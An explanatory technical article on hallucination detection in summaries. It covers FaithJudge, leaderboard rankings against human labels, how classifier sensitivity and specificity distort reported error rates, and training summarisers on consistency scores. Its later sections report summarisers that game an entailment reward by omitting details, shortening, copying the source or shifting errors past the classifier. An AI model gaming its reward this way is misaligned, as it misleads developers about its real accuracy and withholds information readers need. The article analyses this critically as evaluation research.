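Tamber and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an LLM judge called FaithJudge. To assess a new summary, it uses a prompt that includes other models' summaries of the same text and the annotators' findings on them. For each error, the prompt includes the wrong words, the relevant source passage and the label.

The idea is that different models often make mistakes in the same part of a text. If earlier models had confused two footballers in an article, a judge given the annotations could check which footballer did what. The researchers tested this on FaithBench by giving the judge nine annotated summaries of a text and having it assess the tenth.

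With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such annotations. Sensitivity rose as the researchers added annotated examples to the prompt, while specificity fell slightly. The annotations also raised balanced accuracy on other RAGTruth tasks, from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions that models wrote from structured data.

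The judge's verdicts on all 750 FaithBench summaries were as follows:

| Human label | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 396 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 67 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 84 |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 203 |
| Total | 329 | 421 | 750 |

FaithJudge caught 81% of the unwanted summaries and passed 87% of the consistent ones. But annotators had found unwanted errors in 74 of the 329 summaries it passed (22%), so a developer who used it to filter a set like FaithBench would keep many flawed summaries. The annotators may have mislabelled some of the 74, since Tamber and colleagues found mistakes in FaithBench's labels.

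The same judge would work better as a filter when errors are rarer. If 5% of a model's summaries were flawed, only about 1% of the summaries the judge passed would be flawed. But the judge would flag about 17% of all summaries, so the measured error rate would be more than three times the true rate.

FaithJudge also needs human annotations for every text it uses, so a developer can't apply it to new documents without first collecting annotations for them. Its leaderboard uses 511 texts from FaithBench and RAGTruth. The annotated errors come from models released by 2024, and a newer model may make mistakes that those models didn't.

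### Rankings compared with human labels

Despite the detectors' low scores on FaithBench, Vectara's leaderboard ranked the ten models in much the same order as the annotators did. The table compares its ranking with the share of each model's 75 summaries that had unwanted content, and with the share that had any marked content at all, including benign additions:

| Model | Unwanted | Any marked content | Leaderboard rank |
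|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 61.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 69.3% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 82.7% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 85.3% | 7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% | 80.0% | 8 |
| Command R | 68.0% | 92.0% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 84.0% | 10 |

The ten models form 45 pairs, and the leaderboard orders 38 of them the same way as the annotators' rates of unwanted content and 6 the opposite way. The annotators' rates are tied for the remaining pair. A random ranking would get about half of the pairs wrong. So a classifier that is unreliable on individual summaries can still separate good models from bad ones when it judges enough summaries.

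Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank depends on what counts as an error. It tied for third on unwanted content but came seventh when benign additions also counted, because 21% of its summaries had a benign addition and nothing worse. The leaderboard ranked it sixth. The leaderboard's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a low rank is fair under its rules, but a reader who only wants to avoid false statements would rank the model higher.

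Caution is also warranted because the ten models range from small open models to GPT-4o, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. Each human rate is based on only 75 difficult summaries, so the 4-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo amounts to three summaries.

Tamber and colleagues report weaker agreement. When they counted all three kinds of marked content, the leaderboard's ranking had 16 inversions relative to the annotators' ranking, and FaithJudge's had 6. If an inversion means a pair in the wrong order, 16 out of 45 is closer to chance than the agreement in the table above. The two studies combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard's ranking may have changed between them. FaithJudge had an advantage because its prompts included the annotators' findings on the other summaries of the same texts.

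Rates vary much more than rankings do. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's 511 responses with FaithJudge's method. Each cell gives the share that the judge counted as hallucinated:

| Model under test | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

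All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, and two ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. But o3-mini's rate ranged from 5.7% to 18.4% across the judges for the same responses, so a published rate depends on the judge as well as the model.

Hallucination rates also depend on the choice of texts. The lowest rate in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) is 6.26%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the leaders on HHEM's old dataset were below 1%. FaithJudge's texts include FaithBench's hard cases, and the researchers removed any RAGTruth source for which no annotated response had an error. They also counted invalid responses as hallucinations. These choices raise the rates, so the gap does not measure how many errors HHEM missed.

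### How the classifier's mistakes enter the rate

A classifier flags some of the flawed outputs and, by mistake, some of the sound ones. Both count towards the published figure:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models have true error rates of 4% and 8%, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 judges both. In the last column, the classifier has a specificity of 0.92 on the second model's outputs:

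| | First model | Second model | Second model, specificity 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Flawed and flagged | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Sound but flagged | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Reported rate | 11.6% | 13.2% | 11.4% |

When the classifier has the same specificity for both models, it ranks them correctly, but the error rates it reports are misleading. The second model makes twice as many errors as the first, yet its reported rate is only about 14% higher. The classifier would report a rate of 10% even for a model that never made an error. The reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.4 here, so a true gap of 4 points becomes 1.6 points.

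When the specificity is slightly higher for the second model, that model appears better, even though it is worse, because the classifier raises fewer false alarms about it. A difference of 2 points in specificity is plausible, since a model's writing style can affect the number of false alarms, as it did with FactCC. A model that copies sentences from the source would probably get fewer false alarms than one that rewords them, and Vectara's limit on summary length does not prevent copying.

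A larger dataset reduces the error from the choice of texts, but not the error from the classifier. With 7,731 texts and a reported rate of 10%, the standard error from the choice of texts is already only about 0.3 points. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro both had a true error rate of 5%, HHEM's false-alarm rate would have to be about 11 points higher on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries than on Flash-Lite's to produce the published gap. That would be a large difference, but only human labels for both models' summaries could rule it out.

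Reported rates can also be too low. The leading model on the old dataset had a rate of 0.6%, so false alarms can have affected at most 0.6% of its summaries, but missed errors could have affected more. If HHEM raised no false alarms and caught 26.9% of the errors, as in the RAGTruth++ results, a reported rate of 0.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.2%. The short news articles in the old dataset may have been easier to judge, in which case the true rate would be closer to the reported one.

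### Correcting the rate with human labels

Someone who knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for a model could solve the formula for the true rate. Sensitivity and specificity measured on another benchmark can't be used for this, because they can change with the model and the texts. A more direct method is to have people check a random sample of the model's own outputs and count the classifier's mistakes.

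Suppose a classifier flags 3% of 10,000 outputs, and people check 200 chosen at random:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Sound | 2 | 184 | 186 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The classifier missed 10 errors and raised 2 false alarms, so it undercounted by 8 in 200, or 4 points. Adding this to the rate for all the outputs gives the corrected estimate:

corrected rate = 3% + (10 − 2) / 200 = 7%

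The sample has to include outputs the classifier passed. If people checked only the 300 flagged outputs, they would find the false alarms but none of the missed errors, and the corrected rate could only go down.

The correction is estimated from only 200 checked outputs, so it is subject to sampling error. Each output counts as +1 if the classifier missed an error, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if it was right. These values have a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 12/200 − 0.04², or 0.0584. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore √(0.0584/200), or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 10.3%. The 10,000 verdicts add almost no further uncertainty.

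The classifier adds very little to this estimate. The 200 human labels alone would also give a rate of 7%, because 14 of the 200 outputs are flawed. The standard error would be √(0.07 × 0.93/200), or about 1.8 percentage points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate without a classifier would take about 223 human labels, so the classifier's 10,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 23 more human labels would.

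A better classifier that missed only 2 of the 14 errors and raised 2 false alarms would have flagged 7% of the sample and needed no net correction. The standard error would be √(0.02/200), or 1 point, which would take about 650 human labels to achieve without the classifier. The first classifier also raised 2 false alarms, but it caught only 4 of the errors. When errors are rare, a classifier that misses most of them saves little human work, even if nearly everything it flags is a real error.

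Ranking models requires more labels than estimating a single rate. If two models each had a corrected rate with a standard error of 1.7 points, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Even a true gap of 4 points could then easily go undetected. To reduce that standard error to 1 point with the weaker classifier, people would have to check about 1,170 outputs from each model. They would also have to check them carefully, because any error they overlook is missing from the corrected rate too.

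## Summarisers trained to raise a consistency score

Vectara uses its classifier only to measure models. Developers can also use a classifier's scores to change what a model writes, in four ways:

- Filtering removes training examples whose summaries the classifier rejects.
- Masking keeps these examples, but the model doesn't learn from the words that the classifier calls unsupported.
- Selection has the model propose several summaries, or several possible next words, and uses the scores to choose among them.
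- Reinforcement learning has the model write summaries, treats each score as a reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

Filtering and masking apply the classifier to summaries that people wrote before training began, so the model gets no feedback on its own writing. In reinforcement learning, the classifier scores the model's own summaries throughout training, and the model can learn anything that raises the score. It may learn to be more consistent, but it may also learn to copy the source, leave out details, or add content-free phrases like those in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

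### Cleaning the training data

XSum is an obvious candidate for filtering because most of its human-written summaries contain details missing from the article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tried this as a baseline. They used an 11-billion-parameter NLI model from the creators of *TRUE* and dropped every training summary that it rejected, which left 60% of the data. The same model accepted 74.5% of the summaries from a T5 summariser trained on the remaining data, up from 63.9% without filtering. Human raters judged 31.3% of the summaries supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

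The filter probably kept too many bad examples. The raters found only 23.6% of XSum's own test summaries supported. If the training summaries are similar, the filter kept 60 of every 100, of which at most 23.6 were sound, so at least about 61% of the filtered data was still flawed.

Masking worked better for Goyal and Durrett. A summariser normally learns by raising the probability of each word in a human-written summary, given the article and the words before it. They multiplied each word's contribution by a number *M*, which is 0 if their DAE classifier calls the word unsupported and 1 otherwise:

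training objective = sum over all words of *M* × log P(word | article, earlier words)

If a summary gives a first name that the article lacks, the model learns from the rest of the sentence but not from the name. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with loss truncation, an earlier method that drops the examples the model predicts worst. The human rating is the average percentage of raters who called a summary factual, meaning consistent with the article.

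| Training | Words flagged by DAE | Summaries flagged by DAE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The two middle columns are weak evidence because the classifier that guided the training also produced them. The human ratings confirm a real improvement, although they cover only 50 articles, with seven raters for each summary.

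DAE was well suited to finding unsupported words in the summariser's training data because its own training labels came from XSum. In a separate test it found 84% of the unsupported words, though that figure may be slightly high because Goyal and Durrett chose this version of DAE by its results on the test data. About 38% of the words it flagged were supported, but this kind of error matters less than missing an unsupported word. Masking a supported word loses only a little training data, whereas leaving an unsupported word unmasked trains the summariser to produce unsupported words.

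### An entailment score as the reward

The idea of rewarding entailment is older than either study. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe a 2018 summariser whose training already used an entailment score as the reward. Roit and colleagues applied it to much larger models, starting from a T5 model that they had trained on XSum in the ordinary way. They then repeated these steps:

1. The summariser writes a summary of an article.
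2. The NLI model reads both texts, and the logarithm of its entailment probability becomes the reward for the whole summary.
3. For each word, a second term compares the probability that the current summariser gives it with the probability that the original summariser would have given it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the summariser to increase the combined reward.

For a whole summary, the combined reward is

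(1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × sum over all words of log(P_original / P_current)

The second term keeps the summariser close to its starting point. On average, it equals minus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without this term, the summariser could lose its ability to summarise and produce whatever text the NLI model scores highest.

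The number α sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose a change to a summary raises its entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but uses words that have a probability of 0.8 under the current model and 0.2 under the original. With α at 0.1, the change gains 0.9 × log 9, or 1.98, and each such word subtracts 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. The result is a net gain unless the change needs 15 or more of these words. With α at 0.2, seven are enough to cancel the gain.

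Roit and colleagues trained one model with each of these values. The model with the weaker penalty also sampled its words more randomly, so the penalty is not the only difference between them. Three raters judged each model's summaries of 100 articles, answering "no" for even a slight fault.

| | Ordinary training | Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the NLI model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
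| Q² score | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries doubled. Q², a question-answering metric not used in training, also rose. Reinforcement learning therefore made much better use of the NLI model than filtering did, probably because it corrected the summariser's own mistakes.

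The summaries got shorter, which left fewer places for an error, but this explains only some of the gain. If every word had the same independent chance of introducing an error, cutting the length from 21.7 to 17.7 words would raise the share of supported summaries from 27% to about 35%, far short of the actual 57%.

The summariser also learned which details to leave out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the NLI model's label changed during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the new summary had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. One summary reported arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and a later version mentioned only the arrests. The raters evidently didn't mind such omissions, but they would matter to a reader who needed to know the reason for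 the arrests.

The effect was much stronger in a smaller summariser. When Roit and colleagues applied the same method to a 220-million-parameter T5, its summaries shrank to half the length of the human-written ones while its entailment rate rose. They call this "hacking" the reward. One of their explanations is that a small original model gives weaker guidance about what a good summary looks like, so the penalty is less effective.

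Developers can also make the score depend on length. *ScholarSum* (2026), which evaluates summaries of academic papers, multiplies the MiniCheck score by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when a summary of *c* tokens is shorter than its reference of *r* tokens. A summary half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. The penalty discourages empty summaries but also lowers the scores of good short ones.

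### The errors that remain

A reward cannot teach a summariser to avoid errors that the classifier misses. By majority vote, raters judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty model unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. The NLI model had passed most of these 28 summaries. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him an ambassador. He had been one, so the NLI model may have relied on what it had learned in training instead of on the article.

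This changes what the classifier's score means. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a classifier detects 12 of them with no false alarms. Training then removes 10 of the 12 detectable errors and none of the others. In a less favourable case, shown in the last column, training removes only 6 of the 12 and changes another 4 into a form that the classifier misses.

| | Before training | After training | After, with 4 errors changed |
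|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Flagged | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 88% |

The reported error rate falls from 12% to 2%, a drop of more than four-fifths, while the true rate only halves. The classifier hasn't changed, but its sensitivity is lower because training removed the errors it was good at finding. Accuracy stays at 92% in the second column, so it doesn't show this loss of sensitivity.

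Measurements of the classifier made before the summariser was trained are therefore no longer valid. A developer who assumed the classifier still caught 60% of errors would divide the flagged rate of 2% by 0.6 and estimate a true error rate of 3.3%, when it is 10%. Correcting the rate with human labels, as described for Vectara's leaderboard, requires labels for the trained model's outputs.

Roit and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The share of summaries that the NLI model rejected fell by 85%, from 36% to 5%, while the share that raters judged unsupported fell by only 40%, from 73% to 43%. After training, the NLI model's sensitivity was at most 12%, even if every summary it rejected was flawed. Before training, its sensitivity was at most 50%, and it could have been as low as 12% only if the model had been rejecting nearly every sound summary. These limits are approximate because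 the rejection rates come from the full test set and the ratings from 100 articles.

### Copying as a shortcut

A summariser that copies more of its source makes fewer errors, so a method can improve consistency without making the model any better at paraphrasing. To test for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted the training examples into four groups by how many of the summary's words also occur in the source, and trained a BART summariser on each group. None of the four summarisers used any technique for improving consistency, so comparing them shows how much consistency a model gains from copying alone.

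People then judged each model's summaries of 200 texts. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, the share judged consistent rose from 71.8% for the model that copied least to 89.2% for the one that copied most. The table compares other methods with this benchmark. The last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest of the four models.

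| Method on Gigaword | Words found in the source | Judged consistent | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Masking with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selection with a classifier | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Goyal and Durrett's masking method improved on ordinary training by 3 points, but a model could have done as well by copying more. On Wikihow, a collection of how-to instructions, a similar estimate shows masking beating the benchmark by only about 0.3 points. That estimate assumes that two columns in the paper's Wikihow table are swapped, as its other tables suggest. These results don't disprove the human-rated gain on XSum, where the training summaries contain many more invented details for the mask to remove. But Goyal and Durrett did not report how much their XSum summaries copied,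 so how much of that gain came from copying is unknown.

The selection method in the last row did better than copying alone. For each text, the four models wrote one summary each, and a version of FactCC chose the summary with the fewest copied words among those it classified as consistent. Ladhak and colleagues first had to fine-tune FactCC on their own human labels, because the original version worked poorly on these texts. When they used the human judgments to choose instead, 98.0% of the chosen summaries were consistent, with about the same amount of copying. The 14-point gap between this and the classifier's result is roughly the loss in consistency caused by the classifier's mistakes. It is somewhat exaggerated, because they used the same judgments to choose the summaries and to score them.

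Copying more words probably explains little of Roit and colleagues' result. The share of summary words found in the article rose by 6 points. On the Gigaword benchmark, even in the range where consistency rises fastest with copying, 6 points of extra copying add only about 4.5 points of consistency, while their raters observed a gain of 29 points. Gigaword's headlines differ from XSum summaries, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

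Training a summariser to raise these classifiers' scores may encourage copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared FactCC and DAE with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

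They also checked how often each measure put two summarisation systems in the same order as people did, first for all 16 systems and then only for systems that were consistent and copied relatively little:

| Measure | All pairs | Consistent systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Classifier trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

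Guessing would give 50%. FactCC and DAE ranked systems well only when the systems differed in how much they copied. The second group contains only some of the 16 systems, so its percentages are based on few pairs.

A high correlation with density doesn't prove that a classifier relies on copying, since consistent summaries tend to copy more. The last row is better evidence. Durmus and colleagues trained a classifier on FactCC's artificial errors and gave it a second task, predicting density. They reversed the training signal for this second task so that the classifier's internal representations came to contain less information about density. Its correlation with density fell to 0.28 and its rankings improved, while the same model without the second task scored only 27.7% on the harder pairs. A summariser rewarded with FactCC or DAE scores could probably raise them most easily by copying longer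 passages.

### Who checks the result

Using the same classifier to guide and to evaluate a method can hide all of these problems. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) uses an editing model to remove errors from summaries. The researchers edited either every summary or only those that FactCC rejected, and evaluated both versions with FactCC and DAE. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART, editing only the rejected summaries gave a higher FactCC score than editing all of them (76.0 against 75.5) but a lower DAE score (75.4 against 75.7). The differences are tiny, but a reader who saw only the FactCC scores would prefer the version with the lower DAE score. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) advises against measuring progress with metrics that need no human-written reference, partly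 because developers can optimise them directly.

More recent studies usually evaluate with a different metric. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two similar summaries of each document and scored both with SummaC-Conv and a measure of sentence similarity. They kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs in a sample. They then trained the model to make the higher-scoring summary more likely than the other.

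On XSum, training with two consistency metrics raised BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's from 86.1 to 88.7. Training with only one metric was riskier. With SummaC-Conv alone, the Llama model's AlignScore fell to 84.3 in one of two set-ups.

AlignScore wasn't used in the training, but it isn't fully independent of SummaC-Conv. Both build on NLI, and filler raised the scores of both in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, so a summariser that learned to exploit one might also score higher on the other. Ye and colleagues used no human raters, but they had GPT-4o-mini compare the overall quality of the summaries. It chose those from ordinary training in seven of eight comparisons. Its stated reason was that they contained more detail, which the new training had led the models to leave out.

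In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) applied selection to single words. As a Llama model writes a summary, a small classifier estimates the probability *p* that the source supports the text so far with each likely next token added. If *p* is below 0.5, the method lowers the token's score by adding a multiple of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is negative. In one example, the model was about to call a goalkeeper "Jeremy", but the lower score led it to write "Nicky", the name in the article.

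Two other models, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and GPT-4.1, evaluated the finished summaries. On XSum, guidance raised the share of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's sentences that MiniCheck passed from 81.5% to 87.0%, and raised GPT-4.1's average rating from 3.63 to 3.84. Agreement between two evaluators is better evidence than a single score, but they don't always agree. MiniCheck rated a guided 3-billion-parameter model slightly above the unguided 8-billion-parameter one (82.4% to 81.5%), while GPT-4.1 rated it slightly below (3.59 to 3.63). Harary and colleagues warn that their classifier can pass unsupported content, and that the resulting summaries may look more trustworthy than they are.

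The measured gains also shrink as models improve. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer correct summaries over copies with inserted errors. The faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter one, which also scored 0.96 after ordinary training on the correct summaries. The scores alone don't show whether the larger model had few errors left or still made errors that the metric misses.

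Some researchers change the form of the reward instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks a model's answers against retrieved documents and gives an all-or-nothing reward, so a wrong answer cannot earn more by adding correct but empty sentences. However, an answer still earns the full reward if the checker misses its errors. The researchers also stop training if the model loses more than 10% on any of several tests of general ability. The trained models more often decline to answer or admit uncertainty.

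*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only a correct final answer made small reasoning models more likely to include unsupported statements in reasoning that led to correct answers. The paper's method, which rewards the faithfulness of individual steps, reduced these errors, although the evaluation relied partly on an LLM judge.
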